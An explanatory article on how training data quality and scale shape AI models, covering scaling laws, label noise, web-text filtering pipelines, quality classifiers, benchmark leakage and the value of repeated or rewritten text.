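# Training Data Quality and Scale: How Data, Labels and Engagement Signals Shape AI Behaviour

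## What training data does, and what quality and scale mean

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts the system in many small steps until its output fits the examples, rather than writing rules for what a chatbot should answer or which video a feed should show next. The examples therefore determine most of what the system does. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained mostly on web text, and then on answers and judgments that people deliberately provide. Recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos in a feed, are trained on records of what users clicked and watched.

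A developer who wants a better system can collect more examples or better ones, but these goals often conflict. Filtering out poor web pages leaves fewer pages to learn from, and the fee for one expert's judgment would buy many cheaper ones. Researchers have argued over which to prefer since at least 2001, often misunderstanding one another because "quality" means several things, some of which matter far more than others.

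### How data enters a system

A language model starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters. Model size is the number of parameters. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google's subsidiary DeepMind and the reference point for much later theory, has 70 billion. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which, as Communications of the ACM explains, are roughly short words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

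The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text, so lower is better. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the loss of a model that guesses blindly at about 10.8. Their best one-billion-parameter model, trained on a small sample of the web, reached 3.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 29 for the right token.

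Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^23 operations. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Training for four epochs takes four times as much compute as training for one, although the last three add no new text.

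A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often made up of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The model is still learning to predict text, but now someone has written the text specifically to train it.

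In training on rewards, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which they would prefer. A reward that wrongly favours some trait will favour it in every answer, including kinds of answer that no annotator saw, whereas a bad demonstration gives the model only one bad example.

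Each time a recommender system shows an item, it logs whether the user clicked, shared it or scrolled past, and how long they watched. A model trained on these logs predicts how a given user will respond to a given item, and the system ranks the items with the highest predicted response first. Users' responses to that ranking become the next day's logs. Users therefore label the training data without meaning to, and only for the items the system showed them.

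### Four things called quality

Data quality is hard to define. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) describes AI models that work out how to clean pretraining text. Its working definition of good text for those models is text that is natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. A web page can easily meet two of these criteria and fail the other three. It helps to distinguish four properties.

Freedom from noise means that the text has no leftover page code, garbled characters or repeated menus. Correctness means that the statements are true, or that the label on an example is the right one. Coverage means that the data includes the subjects, languages and situations the model will meet in use. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) points out that database research has long listed coverage as "completeness". Fidelity means that the examples show the behaviour the developer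 or the user wants. Inspecting the text alone can't establish fidelity, because it depends on what that person wants.

Text can be clean and still be unwanted in training data. *PAGnol* (2021) describes a French language model whose developers first trained it on a web collection with only simple filtering for language, duplicates and noise. Given the harmless opening "Bonjour je suis" ("Hello I am"), the model often produced pornography, though an estimate cited in the paper puts explicit content at just 0.5% of the collection. That content was real French, much of it presumably grammatical, and did not count as noise. The developers switched to another dataset.

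Removing noise can also reduce coverage. When Mohri and colleagues applied a common English-language filter to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 28.2% of the text remained. Most of the discarded text is of little use for an English-only chatbot, but it includes the text most useful to someone who wants to use the model in Vietnamese.

Fidelity and coverage conflict when a developer wants a model to be bad at something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing text on an unwanted subject makes a model's loss on that subject fall more slowly as compute grows. This is what the developer wanted, but it also makes the model worse for users with legitimate questions about the subject.

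Filtering for quality may also inflate test scores. Developers often score web pages with a quality classifier, a small model that has learned to recognise, for example, educational writing. Benchmark questions look very educational, so *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of French and English models, argues that such classifiers probably raise the share of leaked test questions in the training text. The model is then tested on some questions it was trained on. *Gaperon* instead uses a classifier that favours good language over educational value. Judging the two classifiers by benchmark scores may reward the one that lets through more leaked questions.

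### Irrelevant data and wrong data

Bad text does much less harm than one would think, provided that it is merely useless. Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The first was random strings of 10,000 invented "words", each three to eight letters long. The second was additional web documents with their words shuffled, in amounts of up to eight times the original sample.

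The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with shuffled documents in its training data, however long it trained. Larger models closed the gap. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training (many epochs over the same data), models trained with shuffled documents did better than the model trained without them, except in the eightfold case, where the loss was still falling when training ended. Shuffled text evidently retains some information; for example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together.

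The proposed explanation is that a large enough network can process good and bad text in separate components, so that one does not interfere with the other, while a small network lacks the capacity to do this. The paper proves a version of this for a very simple linear model, which makes the idea plausible for language models but does not establish it.

But a model can keep scrambled documents separate only if something in the text marks them. A few scrambled words are enough to tell it that the rest of the document will be scrambled too. The first token has no words before it, and there the shuffled documents lost their advantage. A false sentence like "The capital of France is Copenhagen" has the same grammar and vocabulary as a true sentence about capitals, so nothing in it tells the model to keep it separate. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model that reads it often enough will learn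 the wrong capital. They distinguish irrelevant text, which changes the mix of inputs the model sees, from wrong text, which changes the answer that goes with a given input.

On some textbook subjects, web documents support the correct answer far more often than they contradict it. For four subjects from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, the same study searched Common Crawl for documents that matched the questions and had an AI model judge them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it; in medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23. These results are reassuring for textbook subjects with rare keywords, where few people have a reason to write falsehoods, but we can infer little from them about how much of the web's text on diets or elections is wrong.

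### Random and systematic error

Labelling errors can be random or systematic, and the difference matters more than the error rate. Suppose annotators mark 1,000 restaurant reviews as positive or negative and get 100 of them wrong. If they made random slips because they were tired, most labels for every type of review are still right, and a model that learns the general pattern will learn the right one. If all 100 errors are sarcastic reviews ("Lovely, cold soup again") that the annotators took for praise, the error rate is still 10%, but the model learns that sarcasm is praise. Another 10,000 labels from the same annotators will only reinforce the mistake. Checking whether the annotators agree won't reveal the problem either, because they all misread the reviews in the same way.

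Random labelling errors reduce the effective size of a dataset by an amount that can be calculated. Subramanyam and colleagues use a classical result from learning theory for yes-or-no labels that flip with probability η, independently of the content. Under this result, D noisy labels are about as useful as D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. So 1,000 labels are about as useful as 640 clean ones if 10% are flipped, and 160 if 30% are flipped. At 50%, the labels are useless. Below 50%, a developer can compensate for the errors by collecting more labels.

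Networks can tolerate a great deal of label noise when there are more than two possible answers. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) describes networks that learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every clean one. They did well even when the noise favoured particular wrong digits, as long as the correct digit was at least slightly more common than any other label. Performance suffered once a wrong label became as common as the correct one. In the example of the reviews, the wrong label is more common than the correct one when the review is sarcastic.

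### The argument for scale

Programmers have an old rule, "garbage in, garbage out", which means that even a sound program gives bad output when its input is bad. Research on databases supports this rule. The opposing tradition began with results in which more data beat better methods.

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied the small task of choosing between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Other researchers were comparing algorithms on a million words or less. Banko and Brill trained four simple algorithms on up to a billion words. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, and was still rising at the end. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between algorithms and text. One reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*,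 found that even a billion words did not settle the frequencies of some words, though this is hardly an argument for using less text.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira compared the Brown Corpus, a carefully annotated collection of a million English words, with a trillion words from unfiltered web pages, full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. They argued that the web collection's size outweighed its faults, because most of what people write is individually rare and a small, clean collection misses it. They also counted search queries and other traces of user behaviour as data that nobody has to annotate.

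Both papers accept untidy data, but their arguments still depend on correct answers. Banko and Brill got correct labels for free, because any reasonably well-edited text already has "then" and "than" in the right places. Halevy and colleagues chose speech recognition and translation as their success stories because people do these tasks every day and leave behind large amounts of competent work.

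Banko and Brill also tested training on machine-labelled text. They trained ten classifiers on one million correctly labelled words, let them label the rest of the text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the machine-labelled text grew to 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. With correct labels for the full billion words, it reached 98.8%. When they accepted every machine label, accuracy at 500 million words was only 76.0%. They attributed the decline to bias in the sample the classifiers had selected, which makes this an early and clear example of systematic error growing with the dataset.

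*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the best-known statement of the scale argument, is about computation more than data. It reviews seventy years of AI research in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Progress then stalled, and general methods that could use ever more computing power (search and learning) overtook those programs. The lesson is bitter because the winning programs owed little to the experts' insight.

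Mohri and colleagues suspect that web filters will become obsolete, as hand-written chess knowledge did. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, objects that a chess program can generate unlimited games for itself, while the facts and habits of human language have to come from humans. She quotes Sutton's remark of September 2025 that language models are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Her objection seems right, and it weakens any simple appeal to Sutton's essay. A program that plays itself at chess can use the rules to determine who won, but a language model has no comparable test of success in its pretraining text.

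### The basic scaling law

By 2022 the claim that scale helps had become a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the loss that no model can remove. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (2024) likens it to the entropy of natural text. For example, after "She ordered a", even a perfect model could not reliably predict whether the next word is "coffee" or "taxi". A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

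The original constants were slightly off because the fitting software had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these constants, Chinchilla's size and token count give a size penalty of about 0.08, a data penalty of about 0.075 and a total loss of about 1.97. Halving the data penalty would take between six and seven times as much text.

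The two penalties explain why a larger model is not always better. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so for a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less data. The loss is lowest when the two penalties are balanced, and since a and b are nearly equal, model and dataset should grow at about the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and four times the data, and it did better on tests. Developers now often deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimises loss for a given *training* budget, and that a small model with extra training is cheaper to run afterwards.

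In the formula, D counts tokens regardless of their content, so a page of a chemistry textbook counts the same as an equally long page of casino advertising. Quality affects only the fitted constants, which are estimated from the text the experimenters used. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for better data, so the constants change with the text. Several later papers add a quality term to the formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses a different omission, the overfitting that can occur when a model has too little data for its size.

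Loss, the left-hand side of the equation, measures how well a model predicts text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that it is an imperfect proxy for performance on actual tasks. It is an even worse proxy for correctness, because if the test text repeats a popular error, a model that repeats the error will have a lower loss than one that corrects it.

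## How web text is filtered and what a quality score measures

The D in the scaling law is the number of training tokens. To get those tokens from the web, developers have to extract text from pages and choose which of it to train on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives the amount of text left after each step. Beam is Reflection's first open-weight language model, which means anyone can download its parameters. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens.

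### From raw pages to training text

Reflection began with 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. Each page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, and a parser extracts the text. Reflection wrote its own parser because the usual open-source ones often corrupt or drop equations and program code. Later steps can't fix the parser's mistakes because they all work from its output.

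The next step removed duplicates by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each page's text and keeping one page per fingerprint. This left 97 billion documents. Small classifiers sorted these into mathematics, code, STEM (other scientific and technical subjects) and everything else. A language detector then split the last group into English and non-English. Within each group, Reflection looked for near-duplicates, such as a news story that two sites had published under different headlines. Comparing every pair of documents would have taken too long, so its software first grouped documents that shared many short runs of tokens. It then counted how many tokens would have to change to turn one document into another, and dropped the lower-ranked of two close matches.

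After this, rules test simple features such as length, and then quality classifiers score the text itself. Reflection's counts, in trillions of tokens, exclude non-English text, which went through a separate but similar process.

| Domain | After sorting | After near-duplicate removal | After rules | After classifiers | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 35% |
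| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| STEM | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 7% |
| Total | 111.01 | 52.67 | 19.50 | 9.74 | 9% |

Near-duplicates make up 58% of the text removed, and removing them requires no judgment about quality. The classifiers account for only 10%.

### Choosing the rules

Many developers take their filtering rules from MassiveWeb, the web collection that DeepMind built for Gopher. Reflection checked what the usual MassiveWeb thresholds would have done to the technical web text in its finished dataset. They would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each technical domain, about 1.8 trillion in total, or 13% of the distinct text in Beam's training data. One possible reason is that rules designed for ordinary prose, such as requiring most words to contain letters, reject pages of equations. The figure depends on Reflection's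 judgment that the text was worth keeping. But even if Reflection was wrong about half of it, the standard rules would have removed about 900 billion tokens of good technical text.

Reflection instead searched for rules separately in each domain. A language model acting as judge first scored a random sample of thousands of documents from 0 to 4, following instructions that a person had written for that domain. Reflection then rated each candidate rule by its filter efficiency:

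e = (q_keep − q_all) / r

Here q_all is the average judge score of all the text, q_keep is the average score of the text that the rule keeps, and r is the fraction of tokens it removes. Suppose the text averages 1.5. A rule that removes 10% of the tokens and raises the average to 1.6 has an efficiency of 1.0. A rule that removes 40% and raises it to 1.7 has an efficiency of 0.5, because it gains less per token lost. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The formula simplifies to the average score of the kept text minus the average score of the removed text.

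Software tested many rules with one or two conditions, and Reflection's staff looked at the documents that the leading candidates would remove before choosing a rule. They applied it and repeated the search on the remaining text, until no other rule was worth the text it would remove. The inspection matters because the formula doesn't measure coverage, so if the judge gives recipes low scores, a rule that deletes every recipe will look efficient.

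### How a quality classifier is built

Rules cannot detect a page that is fluent and well formatted but makes no sense. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another current pipeline, gives inconsistent arguments and incomplete passages as examples of what rules miss. Developers use quality classifiers to find these problems, and two public datasets from 2024 established the common approach.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced DCLM, a dataset and filtering pipeline. Its rules alone leave 13% of a Common Crawl sample, according to Mohri and colleagues. The pipeline then uses fastText, a very small and fast text classifier, to distinguish a reference set from random web pages. The reference set consists of machine-written instructions with answers and popular answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations (*Towards Scalable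 Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026). The pipeline needs no explicit definition of quality, because a page scores well if it looks more like these examples than like the rest of the web.

FineWeb-Edu selects web pages using a written definition of educational value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to grade 460,000 pages against it from 0 to 5. A much smaller model was trained to reproduce the grades and then scored all 15 trillion tokens of the FineWeb dataset, which took 6,000 hours of H100 GPU time. About 1.3 trillion tokens passed, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). A model trained on this selection used almost ten times fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of a model trained on Matrix, a rival dataset.

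The small model is used to save money, but Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) did without it in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*. They asked a language model whether each document was well formatted, contained usable knowledge and was free of harmful content, and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. An 800-million-parameter model trained on the best 60% of the documents learned up to 70% faster than one trained on everything, and training on even the best 10% gave better results than training on the full dataset. A method that selected for variety and needed less computation often only matched the full dataset, so judging each document did help. But their dataset had 184 billion tokens, about one six-hundredth of what Reflection had to filter.

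Reflection followed the FineWeb-Edu procedure with a different definition of quality. Its staff prompted a strong language model to label each document as keep or discard, then checked its labels against a small set of pages that people had picked and labelled. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the set contained only clear-cut pages, so we don't know how well the model labels doubtful ones. The staff then used the model to label several hundred thousand documents, including extra examples of rare formats and of middling and good pages, and trained a small model on those labels.

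### Comparing the classifiers

Reflection compared its classifier with those of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu on a natural sample of web pages labelled by its judge model, and on the hand-picked pages. Both comparisons use AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random good page above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A further test used about 100 documents that another judge model had ranked by comparing them in pairs. Its score is the rank correlation between the classifier's order and the judge's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

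| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection (fastText) | Reflection (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sample, AUC | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked pages, AUC | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking, correlation | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

The older classifiers do very poorly in this comparison, which favours Reflection. Reflection trained its classifier on its own judge's labels, so the two are likely to agree. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is designed to find educational pages, and the hand-picked set includes traps such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. The column for Reflection's fastText classifier is the most informative, because that classifier is the same kind of model as DCLM's but agrees far better with the judges. The labels therefore matter a great deal, whatever the size of the classifier.

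Agreement with a judge is only useful if it leads to better models. To test this, Reflection used each classifier to divide the same English text into quality tiers, then trained models of several sizes, repeating the better tiers on the same schedule. It compared the results by compute efficiency, which is the compute a baseline would need to reach a given loss, divided by the compute actually used. With DCLM's classifier as the baseline, Reflection's averaged 1.35, so a developer who relied on DCLM's ranking would need 35% more compute for the same loss. This is well above the 5% below which Reflection treats differences as noise, but it is the company's own result, on validation text it chose.

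A classifier can also determine how often a model trains on each page. Reflection divided its English text into twenty tiers of equal size and, after tests at several scales, kept the top nine. The model trained on the best text about twice, and on the retained text about 1.5 times on average. This schedule was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than sampling the nine tiers evenly. It requires a classifier that can distinguish good pages from very good ones as well as from rubbish.

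### Resemblance to the reference set

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) present good evidence against developers' usual assumption that filtering with a reference set selects web pages that resemble it. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a large web dataset, using several reference sets. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. If it had also made the selected text more like the reference set, the models should have become better at predicting that set. For most reference sets, they improved only up to a point and then got worse. With OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, models trained on strict selections predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

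The explanation lies in what such a classifier computes. An ideal one gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. Suppose that tutorials make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while worked physics solutions make up 1% and 0.1%. The tutorials score 0.67 and the physics solutions 0.91. A strict filter will keep the solutions and drop the tutorials, although the reference set contains ten times as many tutorials. The score depends as much on being unlike the web as on being like the reference set.

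Nait Saada and colleagues think this is why the method works. Much of the web is bad, so the reference documents that look most like ordinary web pages are probably the worst. When the researchers divided one reference set into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth and sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth. They also tried a method that imitates the whole reference set, and with OpenOrca as that set, the resulting models predicted it better but did worse on ARC-Easy.

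They also report that training on filtered text can beat training on the reference set itself, by 53.8% to 50.1%. But the reference set was also filtered web text. To make it large enough to train on, they used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web dataset, and called the result the high-quality set. They then trained a second classifier on that set and kept the top 1%. The result is less dramatic than it sounds because it compares a loose filter with a strict one, and the earlier experiments had already favoured strict filters.

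The other half of their thesis, that the gains come from removing bad text, seems partly right. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model with 2.7 billion parameters, reports that a version trained on rejected text did worst on German tasks. But another experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues suggests that removing noise isn't the whole explanation. They made datasets with different shares of scrambled documents. Models trained on cleaner datasets mostly did better even at predicting the dirtier ones, presumably because clean text is easier to learn from. If quality classifiers mainly removed noise, models trained on high-scoring pages should likewise be better at predicting low-scoring pages, but the researchers found no such pattern. They conclude that the score mostly captures style and subject, and that filtering should be seen only as a way to make the training text more like the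 tests. Their largest models had 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether this holds at Beam's size.

### Style and substance

A change in style alone can get a page through the filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At a threshold of 3, about 6% of the documents moved from rejected to accepted (the paper's abstract says about 7%). Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by more. The effect appeared in all 26 subject areas that the researchers tested.

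Some of the increase may be justified, since a clearly organised page is easier to learn from than a rambling one with the same facts. The rewriting model may also have changed some facts by accident. Still, most of the 6% presumably contain no new information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that anyone who wants to plant text in a training set could exploit this.

The language model that supplies the labels is part of the problem. Three students graded each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's written criteria, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. But inflated grades are a systematic error, and a small classifier trained on them will reproduce it over trillions of tokens.

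One remedy is to replace the single score with several. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores text separately for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and keeps only text above the median on all three. Better structure then can't compensate for wrong facts, provided that the accuracy score measures accuracy. *CuraWeb* also requires documents to pass separate tests for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. This reduced 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. None of the four tests checks whether the text is true, so a coherent, complete and well-written page of false medical advice could pass.

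### Leaked test questions

*Gaperon* argues that quality classifiers favour leaked test questions, based mainly on an experiment in which the team hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web pages. DCLM's classifier placed every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, any leaked question that scores this well becomes about twenty times as common in the training text. The result is consistent with DCLM's reference set, which is full of questions followed by short, explained answers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high. Gaperon's own classifier, trained on labels for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour them. The experiment used few questions, though, and on a real web page a question would have other text around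 it.

Real training data shows signs of the same effect. The Gaperon team searched the data of two successive open models for the exact wording of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the data for OLMo-1 and 24% in the data for OLMo-2, which included DCLM text. Some of these matches are coincidental, since a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear anywhere. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others, but a Gaperon model of similar size, trained on a different mix of data, had exactly the same gap. The matched questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into most web datasets.

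Leaked test questions probably explain only part of the gains from filtering. When the Gaperon team deliberately trained models on benchmark test sets, their scores matched those of competing models but exceeded them only moderately, even when test questions made up as much as 75% of the training mix. The Gaperon models trained without the test sets lagged on benchmarks, although a language model acting as judge tended to prefer their writing to that of competing models in both French and English. It isn't clear that the filter caused the low scores, because in a small trial with 1.5-billion-parameter models, text from Gaperon's strictest filter had done about as well on benchmarks as FineWeb-Edu.

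Developers can also search the training data for leaked test items and delete them. Reflection removes any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test item, although a thoroughly reworded question would escape this check. Leaks are less likely to distort its figure of 1.35 than an MMLU score, because the figure measures loss on web text that Reflection had checked for overlap with the training data in the same way.

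## How the value of filtering depends on compute

A strict filter gives a developer better text but less of it. DCLM's full pipeline leaves 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, according to Mohri and colleagues. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens. The developer must either train on the same text several times or loosen the filter. The right choice depends on how quickly text loses value when it is repeated and on how much compute is available.

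### What repeated text is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports more than 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Some models trained once on fresh text, and others made many passes over less text. The first few repeats raised the loss barely more than fresh text would have. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

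The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have been as useful as all those passes together. R* is a fitted constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. D′ replaces D in the basic scaling law. While R is small, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), so a repeated token counts almost as much as a fresh one. As R grows, D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*), or about 16 times the unique text.

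Four passes over 100 billion tokens (R = 3) are worth about 372 billion fresh tokens, 7% less than the 400 billion processed. Forty passes process 4 trillion tokens but are worth only about 1.49 trillion fresh ones. The fortieth pass takes as much compute as the first and adds the equivalent of only 8 billion fresh tokens.

The formula is too optimistic about extreme repetition. It assumes that further passes are at worst useless, but some models trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through. The researchers also fitted it to C4, a filtered English web dataset, so R* may differ for other text. U counts tokens without accounting for how similar the documents are. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained over 400 models and found diminishing returns from redundant text, so a pool full of near-copies is worth less than a more varied pool of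 the same size.

Even so, the formula explains why the best filter depends on the compute budget. Suppose a developer has 400 billion tokens and a filter that keeps the best quarter. With enough compute to train on 400 billion tokens, the developer can train on everything once or on the best quarter four times. Filtering is better if the tokens it keeps are worth about 8% more than average. With ten times the compute, the developer can make ten passes over everything, worth 3.1 trillion fresh tokens, or forty passes over the best quarter, worth 1.49 trillion. Filtering is then better only if the tokens it keeps are worth more than twice as much as average.

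Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of trade-off in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. With suitable changes to the training settings, up to ten passes over strictly filtered data could beat one pass over a dataset ten times larger that contained it. This held across compute budgets that differed by orders of magnitude. By the formula, ten passes over a dataset are worth 7.8 times its size, so the filtered tokens must have been worth at least 29% more than average, unless the new settings made repeated passes more useful. The researchers also built better datasets for the same number of training tokens by choosing how often each document appeared. But their main comparison allows the larger dataset only one pass. The filter's advantage should shrink if a developer has enough compute to repeat the larger dataset too.

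### Adding quality to the scaling law

The repetition formula treats all unique tokens as equally good. Mohri and colleagues credit Sachin Goyal and others with arguing, in a 2024 study, that a filter's strictness should depend on compute. Using models trained on images and text, Goyal's team fitted a scaling law that predicts how strictly to filter at each compute budget. They recommended looser filters for larger budgets.

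Subramanyam and colleagues instead added a quality term to the basic law for language models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g)

Q is the share of training examples that are uncorrupted, and g measures how much corruption matters. Researchers estimated g by corrupting up to half of the examples in datasets of three sizes. For ordinary language modelling, they replaced half the tokens in each corrupted document with random ones, and g was about 0.40. For translation, they blanked out half the tokens in each corrupted sentence pair, and g was about 0.17.

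They interpret a g below 1 as evidence that the effective size of a dataset falls more slowly than its quality, but this doesn't follow, because D also has an exponent below 1. The last term of the law equals B/(D × Q^(g/b))^b, so the effective number of tokens is D × Q^(g/b). In the language-modelling fit, g and b are both about 0.40, so g/b is about 1. A dataset with a quarter of its documents corrupted is then worth about three-quarters of its size in clean tokens, which is what would remain if the corrupted documents were deleted. In the translation fit, g/b is about 0.7 and the same dataset is worth about 82% of its size, so the model still learned something from half-blank sentence pairs.

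If bad text is useless but harmless, deleting it gives the model nothing more to learn from, though it saves the compute spent training on it. That saving matters a great deal to a developer short of compute but very little to one short of text. The experiments used one small model per task and artificial noise, so they can't show whether larger models handle bad text better.

### Dataset rankings at different scales

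Under Subramanyam and colleagues' law, corruption cuts a dataset's effective size by the same factor at every scale, so the cleaner of two equally large datasets is always better. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found a less uniform pattern. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and 9 by rewriting. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, then fitted the basic law to each dataset separately.

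Filtering changed the exponents a and b as well as the coefficients A and B. The coefficient sets the size of a penalty, and the exponent sets how fast it shrinks with scale. The two tended to rise together, so the datasets whose penalties shrank fastest usually started with larger penalties. The curves therefore often cross, and the best dataset in a small experiment may not be the best in a large one.

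The location of a crossing is much less certain than its existence. For text that had passed only the first filter, the fitted data penalty is 1,537/D^0.23. For text that had also passed two more filters and exact deduplication, it is 157/D^0.16. The more heavily processed text has the lower penalty at 200 billion tokens, and the two penalties become equal at about 140 trillion. But if the exponents differed by 0.08 instead of 0.07, the penalties would become equal at about 2.4 trillion tokens, a figure almost sixty times smaller.

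Some of the projected gains are also hard to believe. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the data and, according to the fits, made training 100 times more compute-efficient. The same fit puts the loss that no model can remove at 0.05, which implies that a perfect model would typically give the right token a probability of 95%. The corrected Chinchilla fit puts this loss at about 1.8. The experiments probably didn't cover a wide enough range to estimate all five constants reliably.

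Two of the findings are still useful. At the compute Meta used for its Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens), the best number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182. The exact figure is doubtful for the reasons above, but a developer who changes the filter should check whether the planned model is still the right size. The ranking of filters also depended on the test text. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked the 14 filtered datasets by one of the fitted constants, rankings on different test sets had an average correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5, so the best filter for predicting legal opinions may not be the best for predicting program code.

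### Rewritten text

Developers who run short of good text can also have a language model rewrite what they have. Ardalani and colleagues used this method to turn web pages into clearer prose, questions with answers, and textbook chapters. Rewriting a page gives the model being trained much the same content in new words, rather than the same sentences again.

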